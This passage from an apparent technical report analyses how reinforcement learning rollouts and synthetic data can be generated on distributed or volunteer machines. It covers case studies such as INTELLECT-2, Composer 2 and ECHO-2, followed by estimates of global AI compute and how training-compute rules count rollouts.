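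The specialist stage suits a pool. Each specialist has its own weights, trainer and batches, so the runs don't need to exchange gradients or wait for each other. Ten specialists, each trained at the ceiling of the main example, could together use 164,000 rollout chips and 21,000 trainer chips, and would take no longer to train than one. Separate training also avoids interference between subjects, which Cheng and colleagues suspected in their runs on mixed sets of problems. The number of useful specialists depends on how many distinct fields have enough good tasks.

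Combining the specialists is harder to distribute. The student's rollouts have to come from fairly recent weights, and in the LoRA experiments on slow links, on-policy distillation suffered when workers received new weights only occasionally. The teachers' output is also large. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the full probabilities for a 50,000-token rollout would take about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per number. DeepSeek instead stores the output of each teacher's last layer and computes the probabilities from it when needed. With the 7,168 numbers per token used in the larger V4 model, that still takes about 700 megabytes per rollout, compared with less than a megabyte for the text alone. A batch of 8,192 rollouts would take nearly 6 terabytes.

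A pool could train the specialists at different sites and then send their weights to the site that trains the student. DeepSeek reports that on-policy distillation largely avoids the decline in ability that often results from merging weights directly or training on mixed tasks. But the training loss is lowest when the student matches its teachers, so this stage mainly combines abilities that the specialists already have.

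### Better tokens and the number of updates

Synthetic data can make a pretraining run of a given size more productive, but it doesn't raise the limits on how many chips can work on it. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which required at least 350,000 sequential updates.

Text that teaches the same amount in fewer tokens reduces the number of updates, though probably by less than it reduces the number of tokens, because a smaller dataset has a smaller critical batch size. If the critical batch size grows with the square root of the dataset's size for synthetic text too, training on 7.7 times fewer tokens would cut the number of updates by a factor of about 2.8, and training on 2.7 times fewer would cut it by a factor of about 1.6.

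It is also uncertain whether the savings last at larger scales. In tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters, Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text became less favorable as models grew. But DatologyAI's gain over RedPajama stayed close to 7 percentage points from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues found larger gains when they trained a model five times as large. The largest of these runs, DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens, used about 9 × 10²¹ operations. Pretraining a dense model is estimated to become substantially less efficient at 2 × 10²⁸ operations, more than two million times as many.

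## Training runs that used rollouts or data from distant machines

Game-playing programs divided training this way years before language models did. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. About 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated the games, and fewer than 100 newer chips trained the network on those games. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that began in 2018, copied the method using volunteers' home computers. These computers download a recent version of the network, use it to play games and upload the games to a central server for training.

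Chess suits this arrangement unusually well. The network is small enough to download quickly, and the rules determine who won. The network learns to imitate the moves that a search procedure found and to predict the winner, so games played by a slightly older version are still useful for training. A large language model, by comparison, can be hundreds of times larger, many of its tasks are harder to score, and old rollouts can push its training in the wrong direction.

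### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large-scale attempt to do the same with a language model. Over two weeks in the spring of 2025, Prime Intellect trained QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model from Alibaba, on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. Volunteers supplied the rollout workers, which ranged from consumer graphics cards to full H100 servers. The trainer ran on a central cluster that the company trusted. Each training step went as follows.

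1. The trainer cut its new weights into pieces and sent them to a set of relay servers.
2. Workers downloaded the pieces, often before a relay had the complete file, and checked the assembled weights against a published checksum.
3. Each worker asked a central server which training step still lacked rollouts, then wrote and scored solutions for that step.
4. The worker uploaded its rollouts, and separate validator machines checked them.
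5. When the trainer had 4,096 usable rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems, it made eight gradient updates with 512 rollouts each.

Workers only had to request the next task, so they could join or leave at any time without interrupting the run. The reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for missing a requested length (0.3 for a miss of 1,000 tokens).

There were two main runs, one with requested lengths of up to 4,000 tokens and the other with up to 10,000.

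| Stage | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to all workers | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Collecting enough checked rollouts after that | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| One training step | 22 minutes | 21 minutes |

The weights took up 62 gigabytes, so transferring them in 14 minutes meant an average speed of about 590 megabits per second. A full batch of rollouts came back 36 minutes after the trainer published new weights in the first run, and 43 minutes after in the second. Prime Intellect therefore let the trainer use rollouts from weights two steps old. Two training steps took 44 minutes in the first run and 42 in the second, just about long enough to cover the round trip. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the training GPUs were hardly ever idle. In the second run, keeping them busy would have required workers to start on one batch before finishing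 the previous one, because collecting a batch took longer than training on it.

Prime Intellect sent the complete weights each time. Miahi and Belilovsky later found that about 2 percent of the rounded weights had changed after eight updates. If the same was true in Prime Intellect's run, a patch containing only the changed weights might have been a fiftieth of the size and taken 17 seconds to send.

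### The delay and the stability of the run

Each step contained eight updates, so a two-step delay meant that the weights behind a rollout were 16 updates old when the trainer began a step and 23 updates old by the last update. The trainer did not correct for this. It compared each token's current probability with its probability at the start of the step, rather than with the one recorded by the workers' software, because the recorded probabilities were not numerically reliable. AReaL's decoupled objective includes a factor that corrects for old weights, which the trainer left out.

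Before the main runs, Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of up to four steps, and the rewards rose as fast as in synchronous training. However, they ran this test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with texts of at most 2,048 tokens, and their larger models were much less stable.

One cause was that ordinary clipping sets no upper limit on the importance ratio of a token in a failed rollout. If the token's probability has risen from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, the ratio is 100, and that token can dominate the update. Jaghouar and colleagues capped the ratio at 4 and also limited the overall size of each gradient, which delayed the problem but did not eliminate it. In all their preliminary runs, the model's choice of tokens became more random late in training, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. They suspect that QwQ-32B was especially fragile because Alibaba had already trained it with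 reinforcement learning. A similar model without that training was more stable.

The final model was only slightly better than the one they started with.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

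The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain of 2.2 points on the 2024 exam amounts to two thirds of a problem on average. The model also did not learn to keep to the requested length. Rewards on the training tasks rose considerably, and Jaghouar and colleagues say the gains elsewhere were small mainly because QwQ-32B had already been trained with reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that volunteers' machines can supply a working training run, but much weaker evidence that they can improve a strong model.

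### Checking rollouts from strangers

A company that accepts rollouts from anyone has to expect some cheating. A worker that earns credit for each rollout could save money by running a smaller model. Prime Intellect's main defence, TOPLOC, uses the numbers that the model computes just before it chooses each token. The worker stores a short fingerprint of these numbers for every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the correct model over the finished text and compares the results. Because the text is already written, the validator can process all the tokens at once, up to 100 times as fast as the worker wrote them. The check allows for small differences in the numbers between types of GPU but detects a different model or a more coarsely rounded copy of the correct one. Making the fingerprints slows the worker by about 1 percent.

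Other checks cover other ways to cheat.

| Way to cheat | Check |
|---|---|
| Have a small model write the text and run the correct model only to make the fingerprints | The correct model must have given the chosen tokens plausible probabilities |
| Stop early to save computation | The text must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that had a probability above 10 percent |
| Choose easy problems | The worker's address, the step and the number of earlier submissions determine the problems |
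| Report an impossible reward | The value must lie within a fixed range |

Validators can check a random sample, since workers don't know which files will be checked. If validators check one file in ten, a worker that cheats on every file has a 90 percent chance of being caught within 22 files. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), an invalid file gets the worker removed from the pool.

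The listed checks are weakest on the reward, because workers scored their own rollouts, including by running programs that the model wrote. The checks only require the reward to lie within the permitted range, so they would not catch a worker that reported a wrong solution as correct. A validator could recompute the score, which takes little computation for a mathematics answer. For a long agent task, the validator might have to rebuild the environment and repeat every action, so the time saved by checking text quickly would matter much less.

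### What the 4.5-to-1 ratio counts

Jaghouar and colleagues report that the workers used about 4.5 times as many FLOP as the trainer. They don't explain how they counted FLOP, and the meaning of the figure depends on the method.

If the ratio of 4.5 counts only the arithmetic that the model required, the workers would have generated 13.5 tokens for each one the trainer used, and more than 90 percent would have gone unused. This is because training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so the workers would have done only a third as much arithmetic as the trainer if it had used every token. Prime Intellect did discard groups in which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed, and it had chosen the problems to suit a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, so many may have been too easy. But the unused share would still be far higher than in the software-engineering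 runs of Chen and colleagues, which generated between 2.2 and 2.5 rollouts for each useful one.

The figure could also be the chips' rated speed multiplied by the time they ran. This method gives a much higher number for the same work, because generation leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. In the main example, a trainer chip processes nearly twice as many tokens per second as a rollout chip generates. At those speeds, 4.5 times the capacity corresponds to about 2.3 generated tokens for each one used. This reading is more plausible because that ratio is close to what Chen and colleagues found, although the volunteers' hardware was too varied for an exact comparison.

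If so, machines outside the trainer had about 82 percent of the run's computing capacity but did well under half of its useful arithmetic. The 82 percent figure is the relevant one for estimating how many scattered chips a run can occupy. Adding the volunteers' rated FLOP to the trainer's would overstate the run's size relative to a pretraining run, where chips spend much more of their time on arithmetic.

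### SYNTHETIC-1 and SYNTHETIC-2

Prime Intellect also used volunteers to generate data from a fixed model, so rollouts did not become outdated and contributors did not need updated weights. Its *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) presents two million solutions that contributors' machines generated with DeepSeek-R1. The project began with 1.4 million tasks in mathematics, programming and science, each with a verifier. The company published correct and incorrect solutions, and a selection of 900,000 examples for training.

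The follow-up attracted more machines. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that more than 1,250 GPUs joined within three days and generated four million solutions with a newer version of R1. That is about a third of the number of rollout chips in the main example, and many of the GPUs were less powerful than an H100. Contributors owned some of them and rented others from Prime Intellect for the purpose.

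R1 was too large for most of these machines. It has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte each the weights would fill 28 consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Prime Intellect split the model by layers across several contributors' computers, and each token passed through them in order. If ten machines each added 30 milliseconds of network delay, the model would generate about three tokens of a solution per second, and 10,000 tokens would take 50 minutes. This delay is acceptable for synthetic data, because the machines can work on many solutions at once and nobody is waiting for a particular one. In reinforcement learning, the same delay would use up the time available before a rollout becomes too stale to train on.

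INTELLECT-2's programming problems came from SYNTHETIC-1, and its successor, INTELLECT-3, drew heavily on SYNTHETIC-2 for its own. In both cases the tasks were at least as important as the volunteers' solutions, so the later models' scores don't show how much the pooled generation contributed.

### INTELLECT-3 and RollArt

Prime Intellect trained its next large model, *INTELLECT-3*, for two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs rather than on volunteers' machines (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025). The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Prime Intellect's blog headlines up to early June 2026 mention no other reinforcement learning run on volunteers' machines.

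The software still separated training from rollout generation. During reinforcement learning, 128 GPUs trained the model and 352 generated rollouts, a ratio of 2.75 to 1. Each step used 4,096 rollouts of up to 65,536 tokens and took about 25 minutes. Workers loaded new weights in the middle of their rollouts. Without this, steps took more than twice as long. The trainer discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the policy.

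INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, and its test scores were still rising when training ended. It started from a different base model and had extensive training on example solutions before reinforcement learning, so the gap between it and INTELLECT-2 can't be attributed to the central cluster. Senghaas and colleagues also encountered the numerical differences between trainer and workers that the ScaleRL study had found. These differences could crash a run several days in, so the trainer ignored tokens when its probabilities for them were very different from the workers'.

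Alibaba has separated the two stages more fully, with different clusters for training, generation and environments. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a week-long run on more than 3,000 GPUs that trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, the company's programming product. Five GPUs generated rollouts for every one that trained the model. The clusters exchanged data over ordinary Ethernet, which is slower than the links within each cluster. The paper doesn't say how far apart the clusters were, so the run is better evidence that the stages can be separated than that they can be spread across continents.

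Even with five generating GPUs for each training GPU, the trainer sometimes ran short of rollouts. It was idle for up to 62 percent of a step, and eliminating these waits would, in the ideal case, have shortened training by 22 percent. In each step, the longest response had more than five times as many tokens as the average, and the longest task took more than 40 times as many turns as the average. More workers could have filled the batch sooner, but they could not have sped up a task that was waiting for a slow environment.

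Separate clusters also made it possible to match chips to tasks. Agents that exchange many short messages with an environment require the model to process a lot of incoming text, which favors chips with fast arithmetic. Long reasoning with few messages favors chips with fast memory. In a test at about equal cost, a mixture of both kinds completed each step 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the chips with fast arithmetic alone. A pool of scattered chips would be mixed anyway, so a good scheduler could benefit from some of that variety.

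The results on delay are less encouraging. Gao and colleagues limited rollouts to those from a model at most one version behind the current one. Allowing two versions sped up progress at first, but the model took slightly longer to reach the target score. This was a single comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model, but it covered agent tasks of up to 100 turns, for which distant workers would most need a longer delay.

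### Composer 2

The largest of these models to use rollouts from different continents is Composer 2, which the programming-tool company Cursor released in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. It continued the model's pretraining on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

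The reinforcement learning job used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, the trainer compared its new weights with the previous ones, compressed the differences and uploaded them to cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded the differences and applied them to its own copy of the weights, without needing a direct connection to the trainer.

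This worked because most of the weights, once rounded, stay the same from one update to the next. The differences came to a few gigabytes, while the whole model would take up about 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, sending 5 gigabytes takes 40 seconds, and sending 2.1 terabytes takes more than four and a half hours. Cursor therefore sent much less data per step than Prime Intellect had for INTELLECT-2, although its model was over 30 times as large.

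This transfer work ran in the background, so the trainer did not wait for it, and workers could load the new weights partway through a rollout. Cursor reports that training also continued through many partial or complete outages of the rollout or environment services.

Making the trainer's probabilities match the workers' took special care. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert and change everything computed after that. The workers therefore recorded which experts they had used for each token, and the trainer reused those choices unless they looked implausible. In a model that picks eight experts in each of 60 layers, the record is nearly a kilobyte per token, or about 48 megabytes for a rollout of 50,000 tokens. That is hundreds of times the size of the text, and would noticeably lengthen uploads over a slow link.

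Cursor also found that a faster but less exact division method, used when rounding weights and activations to 4 bits, made training diverge after roughly a hundred steps. Its engineers could fix this because they and one partner controlled the software on both sides. Such a problem would be harder to fix in an open pool with many kinds of chips.

The environments were a large project of their own. Each rollout ran in a virtual machine with a complete programming setup, including a browser. Cursor's platform can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines in each cluster and start more than 500 per second. At that speed, one cluster could start the main example's 54,600 sandboxes in under two minutes. Cursor does not say how many machines Composer 2 used.

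### How much Composer 2 gained

Cursor tested its models and the base model with the same tools.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

These gains are far larger than those of INTELLECT-2, and they put Composer 2 close to the leading models of early 2026. On CursorBench, GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2. Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, the test that most resembles its training. The tasks come from the company's own engineers, and the model used the same tools in training and in the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which involves fixing bugs in public projects, Moonshot itself reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, almost the same as Composer 2's score.

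Continued pretraining accounts for part of Composer 2's improvement over Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained three versions of a smaller 30-billion-parameter model with different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards. Composer 2's total improvement therefore overstates what the rollouts achieved, and Cursor does not report how much came from each stage.

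Separate evidence suggests that reinforcement learning did more than make the model reliable at what it could already do. During that stage, both the average score and the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in several attempts rose. Cheng, Huang and colleagues had found that training on mathematics could lower that share on the AIME. Cursor never trained on the same task twice, which may have helped, but a longer run would then need a constant supply of new tasks.

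Composer 2 comes closest to the kind of pooling a large developer might use. A professional operator ran every rollout cluster, so Cursor did not need to check for cheating, and the clusters had good connections. The run leaves little doubt that reinforcement learning of a trillion-parameter model can work with rollout clusters an ocean apart. It does not show whether the result would have been better or worse with all the chips in one place. The best evidence on that comes from much smaller models.

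### Comparing distant workers with a central cluster

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements directly in *ECHO-2*. They kept the trainer in a data center and moved the rollouts to RTX 5090s, consumer graphics cards that rented for $0.35 an hour. An A100, the data-center GPU in their first comparison, cost $3.06 an hour, nearly nine times as much.

Their system limits how much each worker must download from the trainer. Suppose the trainer can send 800 megabits per second and each of 80 workers can receive 100. If the trainer serves them all directly, each gets 10 megabits per second, and the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-parameter model take over three and a half hours. Song and colleagues instead arrange the workers in eight chains. The trainer sends data to the first worker in each chain at 100 megabits per second, and every worker passes it on as it arrives. The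 last worker has the whole model after just over 21 minutes. Prime Intellect had considered a similar design for INTELLECT-2 but rejected it because volunteers would have seen each other's network addresses and could have attacked one another.

They also give a rule for the number of workers. Let R be the number of rollouts per training step, T the duration of a step, D the time it takes to distribute new weights, and m the number of steps between distributions. To keep the trainer busy, the workers together need to produce at least

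m R / (m T − D) rollouts per second

The rule cautiously assumes that workers generate no rollouts during a weight distribution. In the experiments, a training step took about 1,630 seconds, and distributing weights to nine machines took 1,437 seconds. With new weights every two steps, the workers would have to generate rollouts 79 percent faster than if distribution were instantaneous, compared with 21 percent faster for new weights every five steps. Less frequent updates therefore reduce the number of machines needed, as long as training stays stable.

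Training stayed stable with rollouts up to six steps old, and scores were within about 5 percent of those from synchronous training. With a limit of 11 steps, or 22 updates at two per step, it diverged. INTELLECT-2 trained successfully on rollouts of about that age, but with a very low learning rate and tighter clipping. According to an analysis that Song and colleagues cite, the highest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. This supports the earlier inference that large batches, which work best with high learning rates, would make training less tolerant of old rollouts.

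In the main test, Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The conventional system used eight A100s for both training and rollouts, while ECHO-2 used four A100s for training and consumer cards for rollouts. ECHO-2's steps took 8 or 9 percent longer, but reaching the same accuracy cost an estimated 33 to 36 percent less, based on rental prices.

Song and colleagues ran a comparison that is closer to a controlled test of distance. They trained QwQ-32B for 100 steps on each of two systems, using the same short-answer task as INTELLECT-2. Both systems had eight H100s for training. One generated its rollouts on ten more H100s with an unrestricted connection to the trainer, and the other on 76 consumer cards over long-distance links. The two runs' rewards stayed close throughout. The run with nearby H100s cost $1,914, and the one with distant cards cost $1,826, or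 4.6 percent less.

That difference comes entirely from the rental prices. At $2.90 an hour for an H100, the two sets of machines cost $52.20 and $49.80 an hour, so both totals correspond to about 37 hours. If the consumer cards had cost 39 cents an hour instead of 35, they would have been the more expensive choice. The only protection against dishonest owners of the cards was a check on the format of the data. The experiment does show that 76 scattered consumer cards could replace ten H100s without slowing the run or noticeably changing what the model learned.

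This result comes from one model trained for 100 steps, with answers averaging 4,000 tokens. Song and colleagues lacked the resources to test models of 70 billion parameters or more. An equivalent test at the scale of Composer 2 would train the same base model twice on the same tasks with equal compute, once with the rollout chips next to the trainer and once with them scattered. None of these projects made that comparison. To find out whether pooling can raise capability beyond what a single site can reach, a developer would have to add distant chips to a run that already fills a large data center, and none of the projects did that either.

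## Reported budgets and estimates of the compute available

How much compute pooling could add depends on how many chips exist and how many of them developers already use for rollouts and synthetic data. Companies seldom publish their spending on these uses, so the estimates below combine a few disclosures with figures for the total supply of chips.

### The growth of reinforcement learning budgets

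Khatri and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, took 100,000 hours on H800 chips, or 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. OpenAI reported using about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. In July 2025, xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek's share was lower than Grok 4's even at the end of 2025, when its report on V3.2 gave a post-training budget of just over 10 percent of the pretraining compute.

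These percentages are hard to compare because some are shares of chip-hours and others may be shares of arithmetic operations. R1-Zero's 3.75 percent is a share of chip-hours. If its chips did a fifth as much useful arithmetic per hour as in pretraining, which is plausible for a run that mostly generates text, reinforcement learning accounted for less than 1 percent of the operations.

### What the rest of the research budget buys

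AI developers spend a small part of their research computing budgets on training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
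|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The total spending of MiniMax and Z.ai comes from their filings. For the final runs, Denain and Wu mostly had to estimate the number of operations each released model needed, then convert it to dollars using an assumed rental price and chip utilization. These estimates have wide error bars, and one MiniMax video model may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the company's share falls to about 12 percent.

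Synthetic data belongs to the remaining 77 to 90 percent, along with scaling experiments, basic research and unreleased models, but Denain and Wu do not give a separate figure for it. Rollouts fall in both categories, because a "final training run" here includes post-training, while rollouts for experiments and unreleased models count as other research. The figures are therefore compatible with these companies generating a very large amount of data, but do not show that they do.

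Some data is also generated on another company's chips. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the total is 26 billion tokens. At 80 tokens per second per chip, the speed assumed earlier for a model with 320 billion active parameters, 16,400 chips could generate them in five and a half hours. A large pool could therefore easily produce a distillation dataset that matters a great deal to the company training on it.

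### Chips at the leading laboratories

By the end of 2025, the largest developers had far more chips than the example runs need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates, which cover research, training and serving users combined.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
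| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. Half of its December fleet is about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If final training runs took a tenth of the research half, as they did in 2024, they used about 87,000 H100-equivalents on average, leaving some 780,000 for other research work. This estimate applies a 2024 ratio to a 2025 fleet, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

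Epoch AI, citing press reports, puts Anthropic's total costs in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Neither source gives the share spent on rollouts.

The leading laboratories already pool chips by renting them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates the price at up to $15 billion a year. A developer that can rent whole data centers has little reason to collect machines from thousands of owners.

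### How much of the stock one run could occupy

Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

The table applies the earlier ceiling on rollout chips to this stock. It assumes 8,192 rollouts of equal length per update, each up to eight updates old, and the speeds from the main example. It includes trainer chips.

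| Run at its ceiling | Chips in one run | Share of the 20 million sold | Share of 16 million operating | Runs needed to occupy all 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, 32 billion active parameters | 18,500 | 0.09% | 0.12% | 1,080 |
| 320 billion active parameters | 185,000 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 108 |
| 320 billion active parameters and hard problems | 551,000 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 36 |

Even the largest of these runs would fit in a single data center. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center. If Colossus 2 reached the 1.1 million H100-equivalents projected for July 2026, it could hold two runs of that size. Scattered chips would mainly help a developer without access to such a site. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, or about 77,000 H100-equivalents on the same assumption. That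 would be enough for four runs like the main example, but only a seventh of what the largest run needs.

The rest of a worldwide pool would have to do separate work: training specialists in different subjects, doing runs on different base models, running experiments, generating synthetic data, or answering users' questions. These jobs can all contribute to one final model, as DeepSeek's specialists did.

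The ceiling would be almost 15 times higher under more generous assumptions about both batch size and the age of rollouts. The Tencent measurements suggested that batches might stay useful up to roughly 30,000 rollouts, and in one set of experiments with small models, a correction to the gradient kept training stable with rollouts 32 updates old. With both improvements, the largest run would occupy about 8 million chips, or 40 percent of those sold, but its trainer would need about 300,000 chips and would have to finish an update every 31 seconds. A developer probably could not have both improvements in full, because larger batches seem to lower the age at which rollouts are still usable.

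### Checking the estimate against token output

Another way to estimate the share of the stock is from how much text the world's chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates this output for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of them by the end of 2025, and they made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The analysts modeled the time each chip spends on arithmetic and on reading memory, then adjusted the model to fit 111 benchmark runs. The adjustment was large because the real systems achieved only about 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth.

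| Tokens read and written per request | Output of all GB200 and GB300 chips, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 read, 1,000 written | 20 billion |
| 25,000 read, 1,000 written | 6 billion |
| 128,000 read, 1,000 written | 500 million |

These figures are for Kimi K2.6, whose predecessor, Kimi K2.5, has the same number of active parameters as the main example. The example generates at most about 13 million tokens per second, and its rollouts average 25,000 tokens in length at any moment. Based on the middle row, the example would use 0.2 percent of these chips' output, or 0.09 percent of the world's. The other method gave 0.08 percent for the rollout chips alone.

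The match is this close partly by luck. Epoch AI assumes weights rounded to 4 bits and a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead. Both speed up generation, and the example includes neither. On the other hand, much of the time for Epoch AI's requests goes to processing input, while a reasoning rollout is mostly output.

The last row is more relevant to agents that read long files and tool outputs. An agent run that had to generate 13 million tokens per second under those conditions would use about 1 percent of the world's capacity, some 12 times as much as the reasoning run. In practice, a worker can keep the cache from one turn to the next instead of rereading the whole history, so the true figure should lie between those for the two runs.

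### Supply is growing, and so is demand

Because the total stock of computing power is growing, a training run of fixed size uses a smaller share of it each year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock tripled in 2025, an increase of about 13 million H100-equivalents. If 2.5 times as many are added in 2026, the stock will reach roughly 53 million by the end of the year, and the largest run in the table will account for 1 percent of it.

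Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. This implies that an average H100-equivalent could generate almost 1.8 times as much agent output as a year before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent only by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, but generation depends on memory and the links between chips, which have improved faster than arithmetic speed in newer chips. The same rollouts therefore need fewer chips, and a run at its ceiling leaves even more of the pool idle.

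Few of those chips would be idle, though. Epoch AI's study of a possible shortage estimates that demand for tokens is growing around tenfold a year, while supply is growing 3.4-fold. Its measures of demand are crude because they mix small and large models and input with output. Prices also suggest that demand is outgrowing supply, with the hourly cost of renting a GPU up about 30 percent in 2026. A developer who wants millions of chips for rollouts has to outbid people who want them for ordinary work.

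Research also competes for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. An agent that writes code for an experiment uses the same kind of capacity as a rollout, but the policy learns from that work only if someone turns it into training data.

The location of chips also limits the size of any one pool. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Ten percent of the 2025 stock is 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for three or four of the largest runs. On these figures, competing demands on China's chips would limit its reinforcement learning more than the total number of chips would.

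### What AI 2027 expected

The best-known forecast to give these uses a large share of compute is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company trains a model called Agent-2 almost continuously with reinforcement learning on a growing set of tasks. Each day's version learns from data the previous day's version generated.

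In the scenario's compute supplement, Romeo Dean forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That growth rate implies 18 million at the end of 2025, which is between Epoch AI's figures of 16 million in operation and 20 million sold. It implies 41 million at the end of 2026, somewhat below the rough figure of 53 million above. The forecast of the total has held up well and may prove a little low.

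Dean also expected the leading companies to shift compute from pretraining and serving customers to synthetic data, other post-training and automated research. The only public breakdown over time shows the opposite trend for serving customers. OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving users in 2024, but split it about evenly in 2025. It has a strong reason to maintain that split because it has a billion users and rapidly growing revenue.

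This does not refute the forecast, which was about 2027. The research half may also have moved toward rollouts and synthetic data as Dean described, since the published figures do not break it down. The scenario's daily cycle is harder to reconcile with long tasks, because a day-long training task started with today's weights gives no result until tomorrow at the earliest, whatever the size of the pool.

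### Counting rollouts under rules based on training compute

Some laws use the compute that went into a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers wrote rules like this when nearly all of that compute was used for pretraining.

In a 2025 essay on inference and AI governance, Toby Ord separated inference that serves users from inference inside training. Serving users costs money every time someone uses the model, while inference inside training, such as generating rollouts and synthetic data, is a one-off expense whose results end up in the weights. A rule that counted only gradient updates would leave out the inference inside training. Generation accounts for 57 percent of the operations in the main example and 81 percent on hard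 problems.

A recital of the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, toward the total computation used to train a model, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines do the same. The recital covers any activity meant to improve the model before deployment, a description that also fits rollouts.

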